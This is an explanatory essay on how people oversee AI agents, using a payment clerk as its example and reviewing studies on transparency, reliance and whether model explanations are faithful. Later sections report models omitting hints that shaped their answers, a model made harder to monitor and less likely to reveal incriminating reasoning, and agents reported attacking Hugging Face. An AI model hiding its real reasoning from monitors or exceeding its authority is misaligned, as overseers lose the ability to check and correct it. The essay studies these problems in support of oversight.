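In Ferrario and Loi's main example, a dermatologist and an AI system disagree about whether a patient's skin lesion is cancerous. The dermatologist hesitates to overrule the system because it is more accurate on average than doctors with his experience. He then looks at a display of the parts of the image that most influenced its answer. They are far from the lesion, so he goes with his own judgement. The explanation has made the doctor and the system more reliable together without increasing his trust in the system. The patient, who monitors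 neither, may therefore have more reason to trust the pair. Ferrario and Loi conclude that the public can trust AI only if it can trust some users not to trust AI completely.

Like the patient, the clerk's employer relies on what a person and a system produce together. If the clerk delegates everything and catches 80% of the agent's errors, 0.6% of payments go wrong, compared with 1% when she works by hand. If she catches only 20%, 2.4% go wrong, which is worse than if she had done the work by hand. The agent is 97% accurate in both cases, so the employer cannot judge the pair by the agent's record. Ferrario and Loi note that evidence about a pair is harder to collect than test results for a system alone, and that hospitals are unlikely to publish how often a particular doctor fails.

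Ferrario and Loi also consider the objection that monitoring now may justify less monitoring later. They reply that this works only if explanations help developers make the system more reliable, and that developers then have to confirm the improvement with separate tests. But a user can also learn from explanations where a system fails. Suppose the clerk reads the agent's reasons for a week and notices that they never mention the currency. She takes back the foreign-currency invoices and stops checking the rest, and she is right to do so even though the agent hasn't changed. She could have learned the same thing from a table of error rates by currency, so Ferrario and Loi are right that explanations are not essential, but they are most useful to people who have no such table.

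### Reasons that outsiders can follow

Asking for reasons can also change what the other party does. In *Transparency is Surveillance*, Nguyen develops this point from O'Neill's lectures on trust. Experts who are asked to justify themselves to the public have to give reasons that non-experts can follow. But many of their real reasons take expertise to assess, and some are hard to put into words, as when a paediatrician can tell at a glance that a baby is seriously ill. Experts may respond in ways Nguyen calls deception (inventing acceptable reasons), limitation (taking only actions they can defend in public), or guidance (letting the public reasons direct their choices).

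Nguyen's examples include the National Endowment for the Arts, which funds art in the United States. Members of Congress who suspected it of favouritism pointed to the poor ticket sales of plays it had supported. Under limitation, the agency would rule out plays that were likely to sell badly and choose among the others on merit. Under guidance, it would choose plays because they sold well. Nguyen thinks transparency has drawbacks but does not reject it, because outsiders often cannot tell corruption from expertise.

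A payment program does not worry about an overseer's opinion, so the pressure cannot affect it as it affects an official. The pressure could still work through training. An agent might hold back an invoice because several small oddities together resemble past frauds, and a clerk who sees no single convincing reason might overrule it. If the agent's makers count every overruled decision as a mistake and retrain the agent accordingly, it will learn to pay invoices it would have been right to hold. This would have the same effect as limitation, although only the makers would be under pressure.

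How much this matters depends on whether an outsider can recognise a good result. Nguyen says that some fields have a "litmus test", an outcome that non-experts can identify as a success, such as the score in basketball. Payments mostly have one, since the clerk can find out whether the right supplier got the right amount. She can judge the agent by its results and leave it free to use patterns that nobody can explain. Demanding reasons would do more harm if the agent chose which plays to fund. Outsiders should sometimes ask for reasons anyway. Nguyen considers transparency especially justified for COMPAS, the program that estimates whether defendants will reoffend, partly because its developers had to choose between ideas of fairness without being experts on the subject.

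Nguyen adds that overseers with expertise may lack the time to use it and so rely on simple measures, as outsiders do. The clerk knows more about invoices than most people, but if she has a hundred payments to approve before lunch, she will probably check little more than whether the amounts match.

### What would show that sparse supervision is enough

To find out whether planning and review can replace constant watching, a firm could divide its clerks at random into two groups. Clerks in one group would approve every payment. Those in the other would agree on a plan with the agent each morning, be notified only of exceptions, and review some of the payments in the evening. Auditors would then check every payment without knowing which group it came from. For each group, the firm would add up the cost of the remaining errors, the clerks' time, and any mistakes the clerks made in the monthly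 accounts while watching the agent. If the second group's total were no higher, planning and review would be enough for that kind of work.

Some of the events would have to depart from the plan, because Miller's remedy is weakest in those cases. The experimenters could change a supplier's bank details, forge an invoice to match a real order, or cut off the agent's messages without telling anyone. The trial would also have to run long enough for approving payments to become a habit, since a one-morning trial would make constant checking look better than it is.

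A clerk who checks only a few of an agent's payments still needs to know when to stop relying on it. Suppose an update might have lowered the agent's accuracy on ordinary invoices from 99.5% to her threshold of 97%. She checks 125 of those payments at random and catches 80% of any errors among them. If the accuracy had fallen to 97%, she would have about a 5% chance of finding no errors, so a clean sample is fairly good evidence that it has not. The sample costs her 125 euros, while checking every ordinary invoice for a year, at ninety a week, would cost 4,680 euros. But if the agent is still 99.5% accurate, she has a 39% chance of finding at least one error, so if she finds one, she should check more payments before she gives up on the agent.

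Neither the trial nor the sample is likely to reveal a very rare 20,000-euro error. A limit on how much the agent can pay without the clerk's approval would protect her from such an error better than watching the agent would. If only a few payments a month exceeded the limit, she might still read each approval request.

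## Experiments on whether transparency improves reliance

A clerk who reviews the agent's payments before they go out may approve a wrong one or reject a right one. Researchers have tested whether more information reduces both kinds of mistake, in experiments with nuclear plant operators, students directing simulated drones, and people asking chatbots questions. The extra information often made people more willing to accept good advice, but it seldom made them better at rejecting bad advice.

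### Counting right and wrong advice separately

The simplest measure of reliance is the share of a machine's suggestions that people accept, but it doesn't show whether they accept the right ones. Suppose the agent prepares 100 payments, three of which are wrong. One clerk rejects only the three wrong ones. Her colleague approves those and rejects three right ones instead. Both accept 97%, which is also the agent's accuracy. Excluding time spent checking, the first clerk's decisions cost 18 euros, because she pays three invoices by hand at 6 euros each. Her colleague's cost 618 euros, because the three wrong payments add 600 euros to the same handling cost.

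The share of correct decisions is also a poor guide, because the colleague decided correctly on 94 of the hundred payments without catching any errors.

Researchers therefore count two rates. The hit rate is the share of right advice that people accept, and the correct rejection rate is the share of wrong advice that they reject. Even these can mislead when read one at a time, because someone who becomes more agreeable will accept more advice of both sorts. To separate agreeableness from judgement, some researchers use two formulas from signal detection theory:

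sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

bias: c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

H is the hit rate and F is the share of wrong advice that people accept. The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A higher d′ means people are better at telling right advice from wrong, and a more negative c means they are more inclined to agree.

Suppose the clerk accepts 90% of right payments and 50% of wrong ones. With a new display, she accepts 95% and 64%. Her hit rate has improved, but her d′ is still about 1.3, and c has moved from −0.64 to −1.00. She approves payments more readily but is no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. Per hundred payments, she saves about 29 euros by paying fewer right ones by hand and loses about 81 euros by letting more errors through.

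### Operators supervising automation

The most realistic experiments used a simulator of a complete nuclear power plant and licensed operating crews. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three of them. In the first two, displays showed what the automation was doing to individual parts of the plant through devices such as interlocks and controllers, and the crews appeared to perform better with these displays. In the third, the automation carried out whole procedures and had its own displays, and the benefit did not recur. Skraaning and Jamieson advise caution about extending the transparency principle to automation that acts as an agent. The third experiment is the closest to the clerk's case, because her payment program also carries out a procedure for her.

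Rajabiyazdi's 2023 paper, *The Effects of Automation Transparency on Human Performance*, pooled the results of ten other experiments and also did not establish that transparency improves performance on average. This does not show that transparency has no effect, because ten studies of different displays may leave too much uncertainty to tell.

In *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025), students chose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on each simulated mission. The better choice depended on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover the vehicle. These criteria had different weights, and conditions such as rain could change the vehicles' scores. A program called the Recommender suggested one of the vehicles and was right in 80% of missions.

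The low-transparency display showed students how much weight the Recommender gave each criterion. The high-transparency display also showed which vehicle it rated higher on each criterion and how it had calculated the scores. The Recommender's wrong recommendations came from omitting one of the conditions or miscalculating its effect. Students with the high-transparency display could find the mistake by comparing the graph with the map.

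In the first experiment, 73 students accepted 92% of the right advice with high transparency and 88% with low. They did not reject significantly more of the wrong advice, and their sensitivity did not differ significantly. Their bias towards agreeing was stronger with high transparency (−0.48) than with low (−0.30). A second experiment with 88 students used a design closer to the team's earlier work. High transparency again increased the share of right advice that students accepted, and they made correct decisions faster, but it had no significant overall effect on sensitivity or on the rejection of wrong advice.

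Tatasciore and colleagues then pooled these results with four of their earlier experiments. Across all six, high transparency did improve sensitivity, and it also reduced workload and raised trust. But sensitivity improved because people accepted more correct advice, not because they rejected more wrong advice, and they became more inclined to agree with the advice in general. The displays therefore reduced disuse (rejecting correct advice) but left misuse (accepting wrong advice) roughly unchanged.

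The two new experiments also tested whether people use information better when they ask for it. In some missions, students could choose between low and high transparency. They chose high on 39% of these missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, although doing so caused no delay and little clutter. In the first experiment, they chose it more often for missions they had rated as difficult. Their decisions were no more accurate when they had this choice than when either display was shown all the time. Students may have misjudged which missions they needed help with, but the experiments could not establish this because students tended to choose high transparency for harder missions.

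Other experiments used similar tasks. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, people accepted 94% of right advice with high transparency and 88% with medium transparency, again with no overall difference in how much wrong advice they rejected. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* describes a recommender that was right 75% of the time and showed some participants its confidence level. They became more sceptical when its confidence was low, so they rejected more bad advice but also more good advice, and their overall accuracy did not improve. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, a message told people to slow down and check the display when their trust did not fit the situation. More transparency helped in that experiment, but the message gave no further benefit.

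### Earlier research on advice

*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* describes a 1994 study by Bauhs and Cooke in which information about an expert system helped people judge its reliability but had little effect on whether they took its advice. In 2003, Mary Dzindolet and colleagues reported that people trusted a decision aid more, and relied on it more, when they knew why it might make mistakes, even when the aid did not deserve the extra trust. People may find a mistake less alarming when they know its cause.

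Much of the 2021 research on transparency in machine-learning models was discouraging. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing its large mistakes, possibly because they had too much to look at. Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept a model's recommendations, whether right or wrong.

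*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes two main ways researchers responded. Some tried to help people understand the system and its reliability through better explanations or statements of confidence, while others tried to make people weigh the evidence themselves. Zana Buçinca and colleagues studied cognitive forcing, which *Interactive Reasoning* (2025) describes as interrupting quick judgements at the moment of decision so that people think analytically. For example, a person may be asked for her own answer before she sees the machine's. According to *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), cognitive forcing may reduce overreliance but requires more effort. The added effort matters for a clerk who delegated to save effort.

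A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues compared people working with AI to people and AI systems working alone. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. This is a stricter comparison than most experiments on explanations make. A clerk and her agent may make fewer errors with a new display than with the old one, but still more than the agent would make alone.

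### Explanations and sources from language models

Older systems usually gave structured explanations, such as highlighted parts of an image. Language models explain their answers in fluent prose, often without being asked. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested how such explanations affect reliance. Each of 308 participants answered eight difficult factual questions after seeing an invented chatbot's answer to each one. Half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. The answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

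The table shows how often participants accepted Theta's answer. The last two columns show the share of final answers that would be correct at these rates if Theta were right 50% of the time, as in the experiment, or 90% of the time.

| Added to Theta's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Final answers correct, Theta right 50% of the time | Final answers correct, Theta right 90% of the time |
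|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | 45% | 63% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 48% | 72% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 53% | 69% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% | 52% | 74% |

Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong, so participants who saw only the answer accepted wrong answers more readily than right ones. Explanations increased acceptance of both. Sources increased acceptance of right answers and reduced acceptance of wrong ones, as appropriate reliance requires.

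Whether sources alone or explanations alone work better depends on how often Theta is right. If Theta were right 90% of the time and people accepted its answers at the same rates, explanations alone would produce more correct final answers than sources alone. The two would produce equally many at about 75% accuracy. Below that, sources alone would produce more, because rejecting wrong answers matters more when Theta makes more mistakes. The calculation counts every mistake equally, so it would not suit the clerk, who loses far more by approving a wrong payment than by rejecting a right one.

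Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source, and 45 clicked on at least one every time they had the chance. Those who clicked spent 2.1 minutes on a question, compared with 1.1 for those who did not. When Theta was wrong, those who clicked gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but did not click, and 20% when there were no sources. Participants chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful and done better anyway. The sources were also real and mostly accurate, but *Signals, Evidence, and Context* notes that citations can increase trust even when they support an answer only weakly.

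Participants also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanations contradicted themselves (70%) than when they were consistent (83%). In one contradictory case, Theta's output included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave the populations as about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Only three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves, however, and the contradictions arose by chance, so those three questions may have differed in other ways.

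### Showing the model's reasoning

Many recent language models generate many intermediate reasoning steps before they answer. Companies often show users a summary of these steps, and some show the full text. How this text affects readers is a separate question from whether it accurately describes how the model reached its answer.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied readers who could not easily check the answer themselves. High school graduates each judged eight answers from a language model to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Four of the answers were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. There were five groups of 25 people, and each group saw different material with the answers. The share of wrong answers that each group accepted can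 be calculated from the reported accuracy and hit rates.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only arguments on both sides help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures support this less clearly than they claim. People who saw the full reasoning were right as often as people who saw both arguments. The main difference was that they were more inclined to accept answers. The full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by 15 percentage points and of wrong answers by only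 two.

Palod and colleagues' main measure was false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was highest, at 47%, in the group that saw no explanation and lowest, at 41%, in the group that saw both arguments. The researchers attribute the high figure to participants' limited knowledge of the subjects. The six-point difference could easily be due to chance, because each group judged only about a hundred wrong answers, but presenting both sides is still a promising idea.

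Readers may also miss flaws in the reasoning. In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 800 people each read one moral judgement about a scenario with an image, together with a model's reasoning. Park and colleagues had planted flaws in some of the reasoning. Participants said whether it contained an error, how far they agreed with the judgement, and whether they would trust the system with similar ones.

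| Reasoning | Reported an error | Average trust, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| No planted flaw | 16% | 3.2 |
| Missing step | 39% | 2.9 |
| Contradiction | 69% | 2.3 |
| Invented detail | 66% | 2.2 |

People trusted the system less when its reasoning contained a contradiction or an invented detail, so many of them were reading critically. Missing steps were much harder to notice, and Park and colleagues found that they were also the most common flaw in the reasoning of six real models. Phrases such as "it is evident that" made readers less likely to report an error but left their trust and agreement almost unchanged, so a questionnaire on trust would have missed the effect. Since the experiment asked everyone directly about errors, people reading for their own purposes may notice even fewer.

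By contrast, explanations helped in *LLM4Trust* (2026), a small study in which 20 volunteers answered twelve questions about how far to trust someone or something, with and without a language model's explanations. The explanations raised their accuracy by 29% and their confidence by 25%, but the study doesn't show whether the volunteers would have noticed a wrong explanation.

### Why the two sets of experiments seem to disagree

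The operator experiments and the advice experiments had more similar results than their conclusions suggest, although the operator experiments are better regarded. The students in Tatasciore and colleagues' experiments accepted more correct advice when they saw more information, and so did Kim and colleagues' participants when they saw explanations. Neither group became better at rejecting wrong advice.

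The studies disagree partly because their machines differ in how often they are right. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 11 percentage points and of wrong answers by 4.6 points. With half the answers wrong, that means about 3 more correct decisions per hundred. If 80% of the answers were right, as in the vehicle experiments, the same change in behaviour would produce about 8 more. Reporting only overall accuracy could therefore make the explanations look like a modest help in one setting and a clear success in the other.

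The participants' preparation also differed. Students in the vehicle experiments had a definite method for working out the correct choice. They watched about 45 minutes of instruction, practised 20 missions without the Recommender, and learned after every mission whether their own choice and the Recommender's had been right. Kim and colleagues' participants were asked about unfamiliar facts and saw Theta's answers to eight questions. Palod and colleagues chose people who could follow an explanation but could probably not solve the problem themselves.

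Practice seems to matter in the vehicle experiments too. In the second new experiment, students did no better with high transparency than with low in the first block of missions, but by the last block, those with high transparency were better at telling right advice from wrong. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that people need time to learn to use the extra information. A 15-minute experiment may therefore measure only how people react to an explanation before they have learned to use it.

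### Whether the cost of checking explains the results

Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues proposed in 2023 that people weigh the effort of checking a machine against what they stand to gain. On this view, accepting a wrong answer may be a reasonable way to save effort, and an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking cheap enough to be worthwhile. A person who thinks only about average cost should check when

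chance of an error × chance of catching it × loss avoided > cost of the check

The clerk's checks on ordinary invoices fail this test because each one saves 0.80 euros but costs 1 euro. Suppose a new screen puts each invoice next to its order, so that she can compare them in a quarter of the time. A check now costs 0.25 euros and is worth making. If she still pays the foreign-currency invoices herself, her average cost falls from 1.50 euros to about 1 euro per invoice. Even an accurate page of reasons would not have this effect if it took her as long to read as the original documents.

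*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test of this idea. In the study, 125 people judged whether solutions to school mathematics problems were correct and, if not, where the mistake was. Each person saw the same kind of reasoning in one of four formats. With ordinary text, people detected 73.5% of errors and took 64.7 seconds per problem. With an interactive diagram that linked the steps, they detected 85.6% and took 57.9 seconds. Two other interactive formats fell in between. People caught more errors when the same reasoning was easier to follow.

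This is good evidence that the format matters. But everyone saw the reasoning in some format, so the experiment can't show whether any format was better than a bare answer. Only 50 of the 500 solutions were correct, so it also provides little evidence about whether people rejected correct solutions.

Other results fit the same explanation. Park and colleagues' participants found contradictions far more often than missing steps. A reader can spot a contradiction by comparing two sentences on the screen, but has to reconstruct the argument to find a missing step. Most of Kim and colleagues' participants never followed a source, which takes time. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), people who tried to diagnose errors in a model's reasoning complained that it was long and repetitive and that its self-corrections made it hard to follow.

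The vehicle experiments are harder to reconcile with it. The fuller display showed the Recommender's mistakes next to a map that students could compare them with, yet students did not reject more wrong advice. Perhaps the comparison still took too much effort, since they had to go through several conditions and three graphs in less than half a minute. But information that makes advice easier to check can also make it easier to accept without checking. Students decided faster in the second experiment, which suggests that some of them used the display to agree more quickly instead of checking more thoroughly.

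The proposal also predicts that people will check more when errors have worse consequences. In Tatasciore and colleagues' first experiment, students could lose more of their bonus on high-risk missions, but they did not ask for the fuller display significantly more often or make better decisions. In an earlier study with a similar task and the same kind of bonus, participants checked more and rejected more wrong advice when the risk was high. The evidence on stakes is mixed, and risking a student's bonus is only a weak test of how people act when a firm's money is at risk.

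Finally, some kinds of information may reduce overreliance without making errors easier to find. An argument against an answer gives people more to read, but it may prompt doubts that a one-sided explanation would have suppressed. When Theta was wrong, people who had sources but did not click on them still did slightly better than people who had none. If that difference is real, checking the sources cannot explain it. However, rejecting more advice helps only if the rejected advice is wrong. Palod and colleagues cite work by Bo and colleagues in which interventions reduced overreliance on a language model but did not improve appropriate reliance.

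The effort of checking is the best available explanation for why some formats work better than others when people already intend to look for errors, as in Zhou and colleagues' experiment. It explains less about whether people will look at all. With a clearer screen, the clerk may compare each invoice with its order, or she may just click through the payments faster, as with approval prompts.

### An experiment that could decide

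To separate these explanations, an experimenter could ask clerks to review payments that an agent has prepared, some with planted errors. All the clerks would see the same amounts, currencies and account numbers from the invoice and the order. One group would see them side by side, and another would see them in a paragraph of reasons for the payment. Neither display would mark the errors, since that would give the first group extra information. A trial with other people would measure how long they take to find an error in each display. A third group of clerks would see the paragraph followed by an argument against paying, which would give them a reason to doubt the payment without making the facts easier to compare.

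Half of each group would first practise on payments with known errors and learn after each one whether they had judged it correctly. The experimenter would also vary the share of payments that were wrong, from 3% to 50%, and record hit rates, correct rejection rates and time separately.

If ease of checking matters most, clerks with the side-by-side display should reject more incorrect payments even without practice, and should not reject more correct ones. If training matters more, the displays should produce similar results until the clerks have practised. If the argument against paying works as well as the side-by-side display, doubt may cause much of the effect that researchers have attributed to easier checking. If clerks with the side-by-side display only approve more payments, both correct and incorrect, any gain in overall accuracy should grow with the agent's accuracy, because it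 would come from accepting correct payments.

The version with few errors would need many clerks. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the correct rejection rate from 50% to 65%, the experimenter would need about 170 wrong payments per group. If three in a hundred payments were wrong, that would take at least 57 clerks per group, each reviewing a hundred payments, and more if some clerks were consistently better than others. If half the payments were wrong, four clerks per group could review enough of them, though four people would be too few to represent clerks in general. This is probably one reason experimenters use so many wrong answers. But someone who finds an error in every second payment will probably become more suspicious than a clerk whose agent makes one error in 33.

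## Whether what a machine shows about itself is true

Experiments on displays mostly measure what people do with a machine's explanations, and seldom test whether those explanations give the real reasons for what the machine did. Suppose the clerk's agent holds back an invoice and displays the reason "amount differs from the order". The clerk finds a difference of 3 euros and accepts the reason. But the agent may have held the invoice because the supplier was new, and it might have paid an established supplier despite the same difference.

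### Persuasive and faithful explanations

An explanation is persuasive if the reader finds it a good reason for the output, and faithful if it reports what produced the output. The 3-euro difference is persuasive, but in this case it isn't faithful. If the agent had displayed "supplier number above 5,000", that might have been faithful, since new suppliers get high numbers, but the clerk would probably have thought it was a bug.

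She can't tell the two apart by checking the invoice against the order. That confirms that the amounts differ, but not that the agent held the invoice for that reason. To find out, she would have to correct the amount, resubmit the invoice and see whether the agent still held it. Few users can rerun a decision like this or have the time to. She also can't rely on how convincing the reason sounds, because people often accept wrong answers more readily when an explanation comes with them. Makers may unintentionally worsen the problem if they train a model on users' ratings, because this rewards explanations that users like, whether or not they are faithful.

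The mistake can cost her money. If she believes that the agent compares amounts, she may stop comparing them herself. If the agent actually decides based on how long the firm has known a supplier, it would then pay an inflated invoice from a long-standing supplier, and nobody would notice.

### Explaining an opaque model afterwards

Many AI models are too complicated for anyone to understand, so developers often explain them with a second, simpler model that imitates the first one's outputs. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues against doing this where decisions can seriously harm people, as in courts and hospitals. If the simpler model matched the original in every case, it could replace it. A simpler explanation must therefore differ from the original model in some cases, and in those cases the explanation is wrong.

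A rule can correctly predict nearly all of an agent's decisions and still miss most of its errors. Suppose the rule "it pays if the amount matches the order" correctly predicts what the agent does with 98 of 100 invoices. On the other two, the agent paid although the amounts did not match. Those were two of the agent's three errors, so the rule fails on the payments the clerk most needs to know about.

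A simple model can also match a program's outputs well and still be wrong about how they were produced. Rudin's example is a simple model that ProPublica fitted to the scores of the court program COMPAS. In that model, race helped to predict the scores even after allowing for age and criminal history, and ProPublica took this as evidence that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that the model assumed a straight-line relationship between age and the scores, which COMPAS does not seem to use. Race may have helped to predict the scores only because the model was wrong about age. COMPAS could still have treated black defendants worse, but the simple model could not show how.

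Defenders of approximate explanations can reply that an approximation may be good enough for a stated purpose. If the clerk wants to know roughly how many invoices the agent will leave for her tomorrow, a rule that is wrong about two in a hundred is accurate enough. But a supplier who asks why the agent held his invoice, or the benefit claimant who wants to contest her score, needs the reason in one particular case and can't tell whether the rule is wrong about it. The reply therefore succeeds only if makers state what the approximation is for and how often it fails on the cases that matter for that purpose.

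Rudin recommends using models that people can understand directly. The maker of the payment agent could do this in part. Reading a scanned invoice probably requires an opaque model, but the agent could then follow a written rule for comparing the amount, currency and account number with the order and deciding whether to pay. The reason shown on the screen would be the rule the agent used, and the clerk could check the model's reading of the invoice against the scan.

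### Reasoning that a model writes out

Language models that write out their reasoning before they answer may still leave out whatever decided the answer. They seem to avoid Rudin's problem because the reasoning becomes part of the input from which they produce the answer, so it can influence the answer in a way that a later explanation can't.

Researchers can't easily observe a model's inner process, so they usually test faithfulness by looking for inconsistent behaviour. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes two early examples. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that a model could take its answer from a superficial cue in the prompt and then give other reasons for it. Lanham and colleagues cut the written reasoning short or inserted errors into it, and found that models could still reach the correct answer, which suggests that the written reasoning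 had not determined the answer.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested newer models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave each model multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. One of the six kinds of hint was a remark that a Stanford professor favoured the answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, so the researchers checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The reasoning that omitted the hint also tended to be longer, so length isn't a sign that the reasoning is complete.

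A reader learns much more from an agent's reasoning when it mentions an influence than when it omits one. Suppose a supplier has written "urgent, pay today" on an invoice, and the clerk thinks there is a 20% chance that this note made the agent pay. She reads the agent's reasoning and finds no mention of the note. If the agent mentions such influences 25% of the time, and never mentions the note when it had no influence, the chance falls only to about 16%. If the agent mentioned them 90% of the time, the chance would fall to about 2%.

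Planted hints are artificial, and these models are no longer new. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes tests without planted hints. One sign of unfaithful reasoning is that a model gives the same yes-or-no answer to two contradictory questions and supports it with a different argument each time. Reasoning models were generally more faithful than ordinary ones in these tests, but not entirely faithful. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison, using only one kind of hint, in which three reasoning models did substantially better than their ordinary counterparts. It also reports that faithfulness varies with the task as well as the model, so a good faithfulness score on exam questions is weak evidence that the clerk's system will be faithful about invoices.

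### A model whose reasoning became less informative

Researchers also measure monitorability, roughly how well a reader of a model's reasoning can detect what they need to know about its behaviour. *Lie to Me* explains that a model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor because its reasoning omits key factors.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The accompanying model card, as quoted by The Stack, calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial". OpenAI says Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information there. The company adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring.

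Astra can still be better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope, as OpenAI reports. A clerk whose agent ran on Astra might see fewer payments that she hadn't authorised, but the agent's reasoning would be weaker evidence about any particular payment. OpenAI thinks the problem may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning, but matching an invoice with an order doesn't take much, so the problem could still affect her. She may also see only a summary of the reasoning, which can leave out more.

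Astra uses looped Transformers, which run a calculation through the same layers repeatedly before producing any text. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts outside OpenAI were alarmed less by the design's effect on Astra than by the prospect that other companies would take it further, until people could not read the models' reasoning at all. OpenAI says that it wants to preserve the ability to monitor reasoning, and that auditors also need methods that do not depend on reading it.

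### What makers choose to show

A display can also mislead when everything on it is true. The maker of the clerk's agent could advertise its average accuracy and leave out its poor results on foreign-currency invoices. The maker could also correctly show that the agent paid a supplier first because that invoice was due soonest, but not mention that the supplier pays the maker a commission.

O'Neill (2002) argues in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, excerpts from her BBC Reith Lectures, that further disclosure by the maker often does not help. Transparency destroys secrecy, but she regards deception as the real threat to trust, and people can deceive without keeping secrets, such as by burying what matters in a mass of unsorted information. Transparency may even make people less honest. Employers, for example, may write references so bland that readers learn nothing from them. Nguyen's account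 of experts develops this point about honesty.

O'Neill uses "deception" only for misleading people on purpose, so a passer-by who sends a stranger the wrong way by mistake has not deceived him. By that standard, a program that produces an unfaithful explanation is more like the passer-by than a liar, at least if nobody intended the result. But the program's maker is deceiving customers if it knows that the reasons on the screen are often not the real ones and keeps them because customers find them reassuring.

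For O'Neill, people place trust well when they can trace a claim to a particular source and check how reliable that source is. It also helps if they can ask questions. Agreement among several sources is not enough, since buying extra copies of a newspaper does not make a story more credible. The clerk's agent may show her a reason for a payment, a confidence of 99% and an entry in its log. If one program generates all three, they are like three copies of the same newspaper. The bank statement is better evidence because the agent doesn't write it.

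Users can't meet this standard for everything they need to know. The clerk can check where the money went, but not whether the agent would exceed its authority once in 10,000 tasks. O'Neill accepts that people often have to rely on someone else's judgement, and warns that transparency is unlikely to increase trust unless people already trust whoever sorts and assesses the information. She recommends "intelligent accountability", in which professionals and institutions account for their work to independent people with enough time and experience to judge it. Outside testers could judge AI companies' work in this way.

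### What outside testers can see

Testers can see information that users never see. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot run by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that each company provided its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company, can see even more. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes them observing models during training, talking to employees and verifying that the company keeps its safety commitments.

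This access can expose weaknesses in a company's account of its product. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of part of an Anthropic risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, METR thought that a survey about the use of Anthropic's models provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its sample size and question framing. A customer who read only Anthropic's conclusion would have struggled to discover these weaknesses.

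Testing has its own limits. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, says it is very difficult to make sure results mean much outside the test settings. Testers also run short of time. Mother Jones, whose publisher is suing OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that three outside researchers had six days on site to investigate the July attack on the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

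A user who relies on testers has to judge an institution instead of the machine. She needs to know whether its staff are competent, who pays them, and whether they tested the version she uses. She also needs to know who decides what they publish, as a simple calculation shows.

Suppose half of all payment agents are good enough to use, and a tester judges any agent correctly 90% of the time. If 100 makers each hire one tester, about 50 agents will get a favourable report, and 45 of those will be good, so the clerk can be 90% sure that an agent with a favourable report is good. If makers can withhold unfavourable reports, the favourable ones are still 90% reliable, but she loses the warnings about 45 bad agents. If each maker can hire three testers and publish only the best result, a bad agent has a 27% chance of getting at least one favourable report, assuming the testers make mistakes independently.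 The clerk can then be only about 79% sure that an agent with a favourable report is good, even though every published report is honest.

### How far the companies have kept their promises

In September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedding independent evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access" at his company. Both companies also signed the voluntary White House accord, which includes a pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators. The companies choose their own evaluators.

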